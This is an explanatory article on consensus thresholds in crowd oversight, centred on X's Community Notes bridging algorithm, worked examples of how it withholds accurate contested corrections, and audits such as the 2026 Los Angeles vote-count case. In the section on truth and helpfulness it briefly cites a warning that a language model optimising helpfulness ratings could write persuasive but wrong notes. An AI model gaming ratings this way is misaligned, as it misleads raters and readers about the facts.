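# The cost of consensus thresholds in crowd-based oversight of AI outputs

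## What a consensus threshold is and how it can block a correct judgment

A consensus threshold is a rule under which a judgment takes effect only when the people judging reach a set level of agreement. Criminal juries use such a rule, as do many legislatures when they amend a constitution. The best-known case in AI oversight is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a correction only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. AI systems now write some of these corrections, so the rule also determines which AI outputs the public sees.

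Requiring agreement across political camps keeps one camp from publishing its opinions as corrections, but it can also block a true correction that one camp dislikes. The balance between these effects depends on how high the threshold is, whose agreement counts and what happens when people don't agree.

### Why crowds judge AI outputs

No company could have specialists read more than a small fraction of what its models write. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) counted more than 2.5 billion user messages a day, so reviewing one in a million would have meant 2,500 reviews a day. A year later, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reported more than one billion active users.

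Specialists are also expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI judges, cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label model outputs, with some tasks taking several hours. The practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) considered experts the gold standard, but seven said cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

The remaining difficulty is that many people do not accept a single referee, and money would not solve that. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe professional fact-checking as slow, limited in scale and distrusted by large parts of the public. Some of them work on Community Notes at X, so they have a stake in the alternative. Meta, which runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States.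 In the rules of its *Community Notes*, Meta says it does not think it should be an arbiter of truth.

Ordinary raters judge notes on social platforms and supply the preferences used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer, usually by using their ratings to train a reward model that scores answers.

### From a plain vote to cross-group agreement

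The simplest way to combine ratings is by majority, where a judgment takes effect if more than half of all raters approve. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a majority of a large group is very likely to be right if raters judge independently and each does better than chance. Raters who share a party or news sources do not judge independently and tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority may reflect little more than which side had more raters.

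A supermajority rule requires approval from a fixed share above one half, such as the two-thirds that the US Congress needs to override a president's veto. Unanimity requires approval from everyone. Cross-group agreement adds the condition that the approvals must include raters from groups that usually disagree. The Northern Ireland Assembly uses a rule of this kind for certain decisions. One form requires a majority of all members voting, a majority of the nationalists and a majority of the unionists.

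Raters on a platform do not declare a side as assembly members do, so platforms use a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that infers from past ratings who tends to disagree and favours items that both sides endorse. The sign-up page for Meta's *Community Notes* gives an example with three football viewers. Alex and Harshita have found the same five notes helpful, while Maria has found all five unhelpful. If all three then approve a new note, Maria's approval is the informative one because it suggests that the note will appeal to people who usually disagree.

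There is some evidence that a crowd's labels are more likely to be right when its members agree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an independent expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. This result rests on one expert's judgment of a category that is partly a matter of opinion, and it doesn't settle who was right on the items that split the crowd.

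Every threshold needs a default outcome for when agreement is not reached. Under majority and supermajority rules, the proposal fails and existing arrangements stand. Under unanimity rules, a single refusal may preserve the status quo, or it may produce a hung jury and no verdict in courts where jurors must agree on acquittal as well as conviction. Under the cross-group agreement rules on X and Meta, no note appears. In a training pipeline, the default may be to discard the rating.

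Goodin and List (2003) proved in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that no voting rule can give a minority a veto, hold both answers to the same standard and still reach a decision whenever one side has more votes. The familiar supermajority rule holds the two answers to different standards. Its default answer can win with hardly any support, which is arbitrary unless someone can justify that default. A rule that requires the same supermajority for "yes" and for "no" treats the answers equally but leaves more cases undecided. Goodin and List give the example of a mild drug for a mild complaint. The state licenses the drug if it is 90% certain that the drug works, bans it if 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it as a folk remedy with no official endorsement.

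### Truth, helpfulness and values

A rating can measure whether a statement is true, whether people find it helpful, or which values the raters hold. An accurate note may still be unhelpful because it addresses a side issue or insults the reader. Conversely, Li and colleagues warn that a language model that learns to maximise helpfulness scores could write polished notes that persuade raters but are wrong. Raters who disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on assisted dying should stress personal autonomy or the protection of patients may still agree on every fact.

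A minority-correct rating is one that is right by an independent standard but held by fewer raters or by only one group. The term has a clear meaning only for truth. If 30% of raters say that a quotation is fabricated and the original recording confirms it, the other 70% were mistaken. Helpfulness has no comparable standard apart from people's reactions, though a minority may predict those reactions better than the majority. When raters disagree about values, the minority has lost a vote, and the question is whether the procedure treated it fairly. Goodin and List draw a similar distinction when they assess voting rules separately for procedural fairness and for how well they track the truth.

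When raters split over a fact, the item can go to adjudication, which means that someone checks the evidence instead of collecting more votes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises that a single careful human may be enough to label an objective feature, whereas subjective features such as tone need several raters because people will often disagree. Contested public claims are rarely as easy to check as the paper's examples of objective features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Still, much of the disagreement among raters on a platform has a factual core, and the platforms do not ask about it directly. Meta has contributors rate a note "helpful" or "not helpful", with optional reasons. A "not helpful" rating without reasons could mean that the rater thinks the note is false, finds it badly written or would prefer the post to stand.

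### A worked example

Thresholds trade off two kinds of error. The suppression rate is the share of judgments that deserve to take effect but are blocked. The pollution rate is the share that take effect but do not deserve to. The terms come from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which defines them for helpful and unhelpful notes. The example here applies them to true and false notes.

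Suppose two groups of ten raters judge a proposed correction, which appears only if at least six people in each group approve. If raters decide independently and each member of a group approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least six of them approve is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 10, of C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* approvers out of ten. The chance that the correction appears is the product of the two groups' chances.

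Members of one group might approve an accurate correction on a contested subject with probability 0.85, and members of the other with probability 0.45. The first group reaches six approvals about 99% of the time and the second about 26%, so the correction passes about 26% of the time. A false partisan correction, with approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.15, passes about 0.1% of the time. An accurate correction on an undisputed subject, with an approval probability of 0.80 in both groups, passes about 94% of the time. The table compares these results with those of other rules for the same twenty people.

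| Rule for twenty raters | Fewest refusals that can block | Accurate, uncontested | Accurate, contested | False, partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (11 approvals) | 10 | 99.7% | 90% | 14% |
| Supermajority (12 approvals) | 9 | 99% | 78% | 5% |
| Cross-group (6 of 10 in each group) | 5 | 94% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Unanimity (20 approvals) | 1 | 1% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

The supermajority and the cross-group rule both need at least twelve approvals, so the fall from 78% to 26% comes entirely from the condition on where those approvals come from. That condition lets five people in one group block what the other fifteen support. It has little effect on uncontested corrections and mainly blocks those on contested subjects, where readers are also most likely to meet conflicting versions of the facts.

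Collecting more ratings does not help. With a hundred raters in each group and sixty approvals required from each, the contested correction passes only about 0.2% of the time, because a larger sample brings the reluctant group's measured approval closer to its true rate of 45%, which is below the required 60%. Such a correction is a deadlocked item, meaning that it has enough ratings but no agreement, whereas an item with too few ratings may still pass when more people see it.

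Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the submitted corrections are false. If people submitted 100 accurate contested corrections and 900 false partisan ones, a majority of all twenty raters would publish about 90 of the accurate ones and 122 of the false ones, a pollution rate of 57%. The cross-group rule would publish about 26 accurate corrections and one false one, which cuts pollution to 4% but raises suppression from 10% to 74%. If accurate and false submissions were equally common, pollution under the majority rule would be only 13%, so the threshold would have much less to remove.

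Evidence from X fits the claim that consensus thresholds block correct judgments mainly on contested subjects. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, reports that accurate notes are less likely to reach "helpful" status when the content is more polarising. The division need not be between left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a second pattern of disagreement among X's raters, separate from the main political one. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, the share that X published fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as this second kind of disagreement grew. These figures cover both accurate and inaccurate notes, so they don't show how many of the withheld notes deserved to appear.

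### The case for thresholds

A plain vote on a public platform is vulnerable because nobody controls who votes. The groups in the example were equal, but if fourteen of the twenty raters belonged to the side that likes the false partisan correction, a simple majority would publish it about 55% of the time instead of 14%. Partisan voting is a realistic worry. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) cites research showing that contributors tend to rate notes from their own side as helpful and notes from opponents as unhelpful. Under a cross-group rule, a side gains little by outnumbering its opponents, since it still needs some of them to agree.

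A rule that stops one faction from getting a note approved also lets a faction block one. Truong and colleagues found in simulations that 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress every helpful note with a chosen slant.

Defenders of consensus thresholds also argue that readers are more likely to accept the resulting notes. Li and colleagues argue that trust in a note comes from who evaluates it, and that a diverse group of raters can persuade readers who would dismiss a fact-checking organisation's verdict. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* adds that users tend to prefer explanations that give context over authoritative declarations of truth. Corrections do little good if readers ignore them, so a system that publishes fewer notes but keeps the trust of both camps might inform more people than one that publishes every accurate note. The evidence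 is mixed. Truong and colleagues cite studies in which community notes increased users' confidence in moderation, but also one in which people saw lay volunteers as less legitimate than experts.

The older argument for supermajorities is that some mistakes are worse than others. Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many*, a history of supermajority rule, traces this argument to Rousseau and Condorcet, who valued such rules where an error would be grave because the rules favor innocence or liberty. The argument is strong for criminal convictions but applies less easily to corrections, because a correction that misses the threshold leaves a possibly false post without any warning, and the post itself needed no supermajority to appear.

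### Why the cost is hard to see

People can point to a false correction once it appears. Meta notifies the post's author, who can request a review by different contributors. Meta's rules describe no such review for an accurate note that failed to appear. Under these rules, a note stays hidden both when contributors agree that it is unhelpful and when they cannot agree. In either case, the post looks to readers as if it never needed correcting.

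Even an inspection of the rejected notes can mislead an auditor about what share of accurate notes the rule blocks. In the pool of 1,000 submissions above, the cross-group rule blocks about 973, of which 74, or 8%, are accurate. An auditor who sampled the rejected notes would find that more than nine in ten were rightly blocked, although the rule had blocked three-quarters of the accurate notes. Truong and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations of X's basic publication rule. Helpful notes rarely made up more than 20% of the unpublished ones, which on its own suggests an accurate system, but in most conditions more than 40% of all helpful notes went unpublished.

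X lets anyone download its notes and ratings, including those for notes the public never saw. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* examined almost two million of the notes and found that the vast majority had the status "Needs More Ratings". That status covers both notes that few people have rated and notes on which many raters have disagreed, so a deadlocked note can appear to be merely waiting for votes.

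## How Community Notes on X decides which corrections to show

When X, then called Twitter, began the programme in January 2021, it decided which notes to show by counting ratings. It showed a note if at least 84% of raters marked it helpful and rejected it if 29% or fewer did. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reports that X replaced this count with a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022. X publishes the algorithm's code and data, so outside researchers can recompute the scores and work out why a note did or did not appear.

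### From proposal to decision

A user with six months of history on X and a verified phone number can join Community Notes as a rater, and raters who build up a good enough record can then write notes (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). By June 2026, 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, who have since extended the count in their 2025 paper, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*.

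The writer of a note first states whether the post is misleading. A note can appear beneath the post only if its writer called the post misleading. Contributors can use the other notes to argue that no note is needed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025 and found that writers had called the post misleading in 73% of them.

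Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". Raters choose "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the algorithm converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. "Somewhat Helpful" made up only 3.0% of the ratings that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, against 59.5% for "Helpful" and 37.5% for "Not Helpful". The algorithm scores a note once it has five ratings and counts only raters who have rated at least ten notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that notes generally need about ten ratings before they appear and about five before X rejects them. The status can change as ratings arrive, until X locks it two weeks after the note was written.

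### The scoring model

The algorithm tries to predict every rating from four ingredients:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global mean reflects how generous raters are overall. Raters who mark almost everything helpful have high leniency, so their approval adds little to a note's score. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The model multiplies the two viewpoints, so it predicts a higher rating when their signs match and a lower one when they differ. The viewpoints come entirely from past ratings.

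The algorithm chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions come close to the actual ratings. It also adds a penalty for large numbers, which keeps it from reading too much into a few ratings. As Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set it out, the quantity to minimise is:

sum of (actual − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squares of the global mean, leniencies and helpfulness scores) + 0.03 × (squares of the viewpoints)

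The penalty on the helpfulness term is five times the penalty on the viewpoint term. When favourable ratings could mean either that a note is good or that it suits the people who happened to rate it, the second explanation carries the smaller penalty. One-sided support therefore ends up mostly in the viewpoint term, where it cannot help the note appear.

Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its helpfulness score is above about 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recomputed scores for notes written since 2024 and found none below 0.4 with "Helpful" status. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) puts the cut-off for rejection at −0.05. A note that scores between the two cut-offs keeps the status "Needs More Ratings", even if thousands of people have rated it.

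### A worked example

Suppose the raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8, and the algorithm already has good estimates of these from earlier notes. The global mean is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data, and each rater has a leniency of 0.25, the average in their simulations. The predicted rating for a note with zero helpfulness and zero viewpoint is then 0.42. If the note's ratings are higher than that, the difference must come from its helpfulness or its viewpoint.

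The table gives the scores that minimise the formula for four notes with twenty ratings each.

| Note | "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | Overall | Helpfulness score | Viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from both camps | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.48 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Few raters from camp B | 16 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.31 | No |
| No raters from camp B | 18 of 20 | none | 90% | 0.11 | 0.46 | No |
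| Camps divided | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 0.28 | 0.37 | No |

Three of these notes have 90% approval and would have appeared under the old 84% rule, but only the one with broad support appears under the new rule.

In effect, the helpfulness score estimates how much a rater with a viewpoint of zero would like a note. For the note with few raters from camp B, camp A's average rating is 1.0, which is 0.58 above the starting point of 0.42. Camp B's average is 0.5, which is 0.08 above it. The note's score of 0.33 is midway between 0.58 and 0.08, although camp A supplied four times as many ratings. Adding more supporters from camp A would not raise the score.

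For the note that nobody from camp B has rated, the ratings alone cannot show whether it is good or merely partisan. Its average rating is 0.48 above the starting point. A helpfulness score of 0.48 would explain that with a penalty of 0.035, and a viewpoint of 0.6 would explain it with a penalty of 0.011. The combination with the lowest penalty attributes most of the support to viewpoint. The note might still do well if people from camp B rated it.

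The note that divides the camps would not be shown even with more ratings. With everyone in camp A rating it "Helpful", it would also need that rating from at least seven of the ten people in camp B. The accurate but contested correction from the earlier example, which 85% of one group and 45% of the other approve, would score about 0.23 no matter how many people rated it, so X's algorithm would leave it in the undecided band permanently.

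The real system is more complicated because raters' viewpoints vary continuously, and the system estimates each rater's viewpoint and leniency at the same time as it scores the notes. An error in either estimate then leads to errors in the scores of the notes that person has rated.

### What X has added since

X has kept the formula and added more models and rules around it. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes several versions of the model that run on different subsets of the ratings. A Core model covers countries where the programme is well established, an Expansion model adds countries where it is newer, and Topic models use only the notes on a given subject. The Core model runs twice, and between runs it drops raters without a record of identifying helpful notes that bridge perspectives. By June 2026, according to Andreou and Sirivianos, X had added a minimum surplus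 of helpful ratings and models for particular groups of contributors. All of these models still give each rater and each note a single viewpoint number.

Since February 2025, according to its documentation, X has also rejected notes that both sides dislike. The rule applies if a note has at least three raters on each side of zero, each side's average rating is at most 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3. Rejection under this rule therefore also requires agreement across groups, and a note that one side likes and the other hates stays undecided.

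The other rule concerns accuracy. Raters can tag a note as "Incorrect", and if that tag is unusually common among raters the model predicts would not use it, the note needs a higher score to be shown, or X may block it altogether. This is sensible because an objection from a note's likely supporters is more informative than one from its opponents. But the rule can only hold notes back, so it doesn't help a note whose opponents dislike it without disputing its facts.

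### Which notes appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes that called a post misleading, X showed 11.97%, rejected 2.81% and left 85.22% undecided. X does not show undecided notes by default, so readers did not see 88% of these notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 9.4% of notes written since January 2024 have "Helpful" status and 87.1% are undecided. The share shown in their data has broadly fallen since May 2024, but the difference between the two studies' results does not by itself establish a decline because they cover different sets of notes.

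The averages hide large differences between subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same periods, each running from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
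| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The gap is widest in the United States, where election notes appeared less than half as often as notes in general. By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. Under this rule, notes are especially unlikely to appear on posts by prominent politicians and their allies. Among posts for which contributors had written notes, X had shown a note on about 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign.

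Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar ranking in data from June 2026, when X showed 10.85% of all notes. It showed 27.2% of notes about scams, compared with 12.6% for Ukraine and Russia, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. They sorted notes into topics using mostly English keywords, which matched only about a fifth of the notes. This method and the different period may explain why their rate for scams is lower than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's.

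X developed the algorithm in the United States, but it also identifies political camps well in other countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested it in 13 countries by estimating users' politics from the members of parliament they follow. In every country, the viewpoint that the algorithm infers from ratings tracked the main political divide. Among notes on posts by members of the US Congress, about 95% of those on Republicans' posts fell on one side of zero and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts fell on the other. The low rates on divisive subjects therefore result from how the algorithm uses these viewpoints, rather than from misreading politics outside the United States.

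These figures cover both accurate and inaccurate notes, so they don't measure how often accurate notes are withheld. Elections may attract more notes that are wrong or merely argue with an opinion, which would partly justify a lower display rate. Separate audits have checked the accuracy of withheld notes.

### A second line of disagreement

X's model can represent only one kind of disagreement, but people who share a party can still disagree about whether to believe a health agency or a large newspaper. Andreou and Sirivianos detected this second kind of disagreement among X's raters by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, with two viewpoint numbers for each rater and note instead of one.

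They judged the extra number by how well it predicted ratings held out of the fit. On a smaller, more recent set of ratings, the typical error was 0.3085 with one viewpoint per person, 0.2899 with two and 0.2892 with three. The second viewpoint therefore captures something real, but a third adds almost nothing. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the second viewpoint brought no improvement, so the gain did not come simply from using a more flexible model.

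The main axis appears to separate left from right. Notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 lie furthest out on the second axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. Their label is a plausible guess, since they did not measure trust directly and part of the pattern may reflect region or language. When they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, a second axis still predicted how those people rated notes on both subjects. This suggests that the axis does not just reflect those two topics, although they could not confirm that it was the same one they had labelled institutional trust.

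Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided left and right least, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into five groups by how strongly they divided raters on the second axis. As mentioned earlier, the share of notes shown fell from 71.5% in the least divisive of these groups to 11.7% in the most divisive.

The refit does not support the idea that X is missing good notes because its model is too simple. Suppose a note cites a health agency, and people who trust such agencies like it while people who distrust them do not, in equal measure on the left and the right. In a model with one political axis, politics cannot explain the split, so the note gets a middling helpfulness score. Adding a second axis for trust can explain the split, but the helpfulness score still estimates the reaction of someone in the middle, which is lukewarm. Andreou and Sirivianos found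 that these notes had low helpfulness scores in both versions and note that X's present rule would not publish them under either. They also caution that some of the notes may be less helpful on their merits.

The second viewpoint axis would let X either require agreement across both divides, which would block still more notes, or accept agreement across either one, which would let through notes that people who distrust institutions reject. Accepting either one might be the only way to get a correction displayed on a false claim about vaccines. But it would also admit notes that rely on official sources that are wrong, and notes that unite people who distrust institutions across party lines. Political division remains the larger obstacle. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, those that divided raters on the left-right axis but not on the second axis were shown only 0.45% of the time.

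### Too few ratings or too little agreement

More raters would help notes with too few ratings but not deadlocked ones, so it matters how much of the loss each problem causes.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set themselves. In one test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. The losses of more than 40% described earlier came from simulations with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters, who were also all honest, and a realistic pattern of ratings, in which the average rater judged less than 1% of the notes. The algorithm withheld more than 80% of deserving notes when raters differed greatly in leniency, because it had trouble distinguishing good notes from notes that had lenient raters.

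Sparse ratings may explain most of the jump from 1.3% to over 40%, but the true quality of the notes also varied more in the realistic simulations. The paper's discussion gives suppression as 30–40% in the baseline case, slightly below the figure in its main results.

More fundamentally, Truong and colleagues' simulations measure how often the algorithm misapplies X's rule for lack of data, not how many accurate notes the rule would block if it worked perfectly. The researchers counted a note as deserving to be shown only if its true helpfulness and viewpoint met X's own thresholds. An accurate note that appeals strongly to one camp does not meet them, so withholding it does not count as suppression.

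Miller and colleagues report from X's own records that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs. If that share also held for the 87.1% of notes since 2024 that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found undecided, about 47% of all notes were undecided with fewer than ten ratings and about 40% were undecided with ten or more. This split is rough because the periods differ and Miller and colleagues left out deleted notes.

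Not all of the 40% are deadlocked. Ten ratings may come mostly from one camp, and many of the simulated notes were still lost even though they averaged about 92 ratings each. Some notes also seem mediocre to everyone. Conversely, a shortage of ratings can reflect disagreement or indifference, since contributors may skip notes they do not like. Columbia Journalism Review also found organised opposition, with Telegram channels urging subscribers to vote down particular notes.

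X showed 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. The Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment. The main problem for small languages is therefore a shortage of raters, and recruiting more should help.

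Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that political content accounted for 65.2% of the posts with notes but attracted 76.6% of the ratings, so a lack of attention is unlikely to explain why election notes are shown so rarely. Low numbers of ratings account for part of the gap between notes that divide people over institutions and those that don't. Among notes with any number of ratings, the least divisive group was shown about 17 times as often as the most divisive. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, it was still shown about six times as often, and most of the heavily rated notes in the most divisive group were not shown.

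A larger crowd of raters would mostly help notes in small languages and notes on posts that few people see. It would help much less with corrections on elections or immigration, where X already has plenty of raters but they disagree.

### What a note does once it appears

The harm from withholding a note depends on what the note would have achieved. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by Isaac Slaughter's team that reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared. They also cite an estimate by Yuwei Chuai's team that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly double the odds that the author deletes the post (a 103% increase). Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues describe Twitter's own survey, which found that people who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post.

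Users also seem to trust notes more than plain warning labels. Chiara Drolsbach's team found that users trusted a fact-check that explained what was wrong with the particular post more than a generic flag. The added trust may come from the explanation as much as from the crowd, so the finding is weak evidence that the consensus threshold itself creates trust.

These studies measured notes that both camps had supported. A correction that one camp rejects might persuade fewer people, and publishing many such corrections might lower trust in other notes. The estimates therefore may not apply to the notes that X withholds, although a note that convinced only half its readers could still slow the spread of a false post.

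Notes lose much of their benefit because they appear late. Half of the notes that X showed in early 2025 appeared within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Some take far longer, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues put the average at 65.7 hours. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* cites earlier research that puts the half-life of reposts at about six hours. If reposting halved every six hours, about 83% of reposts would happen before a note arrived at the 15-hour mark. Cutting the rest by 46% would prevent only about 8% of the post's total reposts. Posts that circulate for days would benefit more, but the calculation shows how waiting for agreement reduces the benefit of even the notes that eventually get it.

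The effect also seems largely limited to the noted post. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable fall in misleading posts by people who had received a note, although their later posts drew fewer replies in the first week.

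## The Los Angeles vote count and other audits of withheld notes

Finding out how many of the notes X withholds are accurate requires checking them against an independent record. This is unusually easy for a false claim about the June 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles, because official records refuted it within days while the notes correcting it stayed hidden.

### A one-minute lag and a claim of fraud

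Los Angeles held the primary on 2 June. The leading candidates were Mayor Karen Bass, city council member Nithya Raman, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star. The Associated Press (AP) collects results from the county's website and sends them to news outlets through an automated feed. At about 8:35 p.m., the feed added new votes for Bass, Raman and some other candidates, but none for Pratt. A minute later, it added Pratt's votes, but none for Bass or Raman. Together, the two updates contained 21,870 votes for Pratt, 12,850 for Bass and 9,521 for Raman, according to an AP statement in the Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026).

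People watching the results took screenshots of the first update. On 4 June, an X user posted that Pratt had received "0 out of 24,000 votes" and that this was impossible for someone with around 30% support (Duke, 2026, *Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes*). The screenshot showed only part of a batch. The user's reasoning about probability was sound, because if the ballots had been a random sample of the city's, the chance of finding none for Pratt would have been less than 1 in 10^3,700. Elon Musk and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, spread versions of the claim.

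Several people then checked the claim. A county spokesman said Pratt had received votes in every official update. Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist who investigates claims of election fraud, downloaded the feed and found that the two updates were 41 seconds apart. On 5 June Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, announced that his office had reviewed the county's records and that the claim was false. Essayli worked for the Trump administration, and Trump had been accusing California Democrats of fraud, so he had no obvious partisan reason to defend the count. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false on 8 June (McCullough, 2026, *Spencer Pratt didn't receive zero votes in LA ballot drop*).

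### Sixty notes on one claim

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling*, examined the notes data that X had released by 10 June. She found 60 notes about the claim on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page. X had shown none of the 60. DiResta later added that one note had since appeared on a satirical post, but the posts quoted there still had none.

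The 51 accurate notes amount to at most 29 lost corrections, since one note is enough for each post. Some of those 29 posts had very large audiences.

X's "Needs More Ratings" status does not separate deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings, so DiResta used NoteTracker, Toronto Metropolitan University's searchable database of X's notes. It labelled nearly all the notes about Pratt "No Consensus", which she takes to mean that they had plenty of ratings but no agreement. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* explains how the database distinguishes visible from not-yet-visible notes but gives no cut-off for "No Consensus". X's rules provide a rough check, because X considers a note for display once it has five ratings. If a note is still undecided after dozens of ratings, the reason is probably something other than too few ratings.

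DiResta concludes that one party's supporters had in effect vetoed a basic fact-check. That is plausible, but her article does not break down the ratings by the raters' viewpoints. She points out that the people who rate a note tend to be those who saw the post, so a note can stay hidden because too few people from one camp rated it, even if none of them objected. Inviting more people from that camp to rate notes could fix a shortage of raters but not a veto. The note that did appear cites Essayli, a weak sign that citing a source the doubters trust can help. But it is only one note, and it was on a satirical post, which may have attracted different raters.

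The rule also blocked eight notes that defended the false claim, including one that put the odds of Pratt's result at "1 in trillions". Another incorrect note cited only Grok, the chatbot built into X. X's Collaborative Note tool, which uses AI to draft notes that experienced contributors can edit, checked whether the screenshot was genuine instead of whether Pratt had really received no votes. Its draft initially said that results showed a batch with no additional votes for him. A later version gave the correct explanation.

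X therefore published no false notes about the claim, but it also withheld every accurate one in DiResta's data. If the accurate notes had much broader support than the false ones, a lower threshold could have let X show some of them without showing the false ones. DiResta does not report the notes' scores, but someone could calculate them from X's public data.

### Accurate notes withheld during the 2024 election

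One viral rumour cannot show how often X withholds accurate notes. *Rated Not Helpful*, a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined a wider set of claims before that year's US presidential election. The researchers searched notes written between January and August for election keywords. They kept posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total, and matched 283 of those posts to independent fact-checks that had found the claims false or misleading.

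For each post, the researchers looked for a note that explained the error, cited a reputable source and agreed with the fact-check. They found such a note on 209 posts where X was not showing it. Another 20 posts displayed a note. The 209 uncorrected posts had 2.2 billion views.

The report says that X was withholding 74% of accurate notes, but that figure is a share of posts (209 of 283), and 54 of the 283 posts presumably had no accurate note. If so, and if the 20 displayed notes were accurate, 229 posts had an accurate note available, and X was withholding it on 209 of them, or 91%. The 74% figure may therefore understate the suppression rate in the report's sample.

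That sample is not typical of X, however, because posts that attract both 150 ratings and a professional fact-check are likely to be among the most disputed. The ratings requirement also applied to all of a post's notes combined, so an accurate note could have had few ratings of its own.

Some of the posts were also hard to judge as simply true or false. Musk's statement that the Democratic Party's goal was to "import voters" is partly a claim about motives. Another post showed Donald Trump telling Christians that they would not have to vote anymore, and the report acknowledges that fact-checkers were unsure what he meant. A rater could reject a note on either post without denying any fact. But records could settle the claim that 17,123 dead people had voted in Michigan. The withheld notes did not all correct one side's falsehoods, as X also showed no note on a post claiming that Trump was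 no longer eligible to run.

The Center campaigns for stricter regulation of platforms and urges advertisers to consider whether they are funding misleading election claims on X. Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* calls it one of X's most vocal opponents and reports that X sued it. Because the Center has an interest in the result and its own researchers judged which notes were accurate, there is reason to have others repeat the grading. X's reply did not address the share of accurate notes it withheld. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, said that hundreds of notes had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month.

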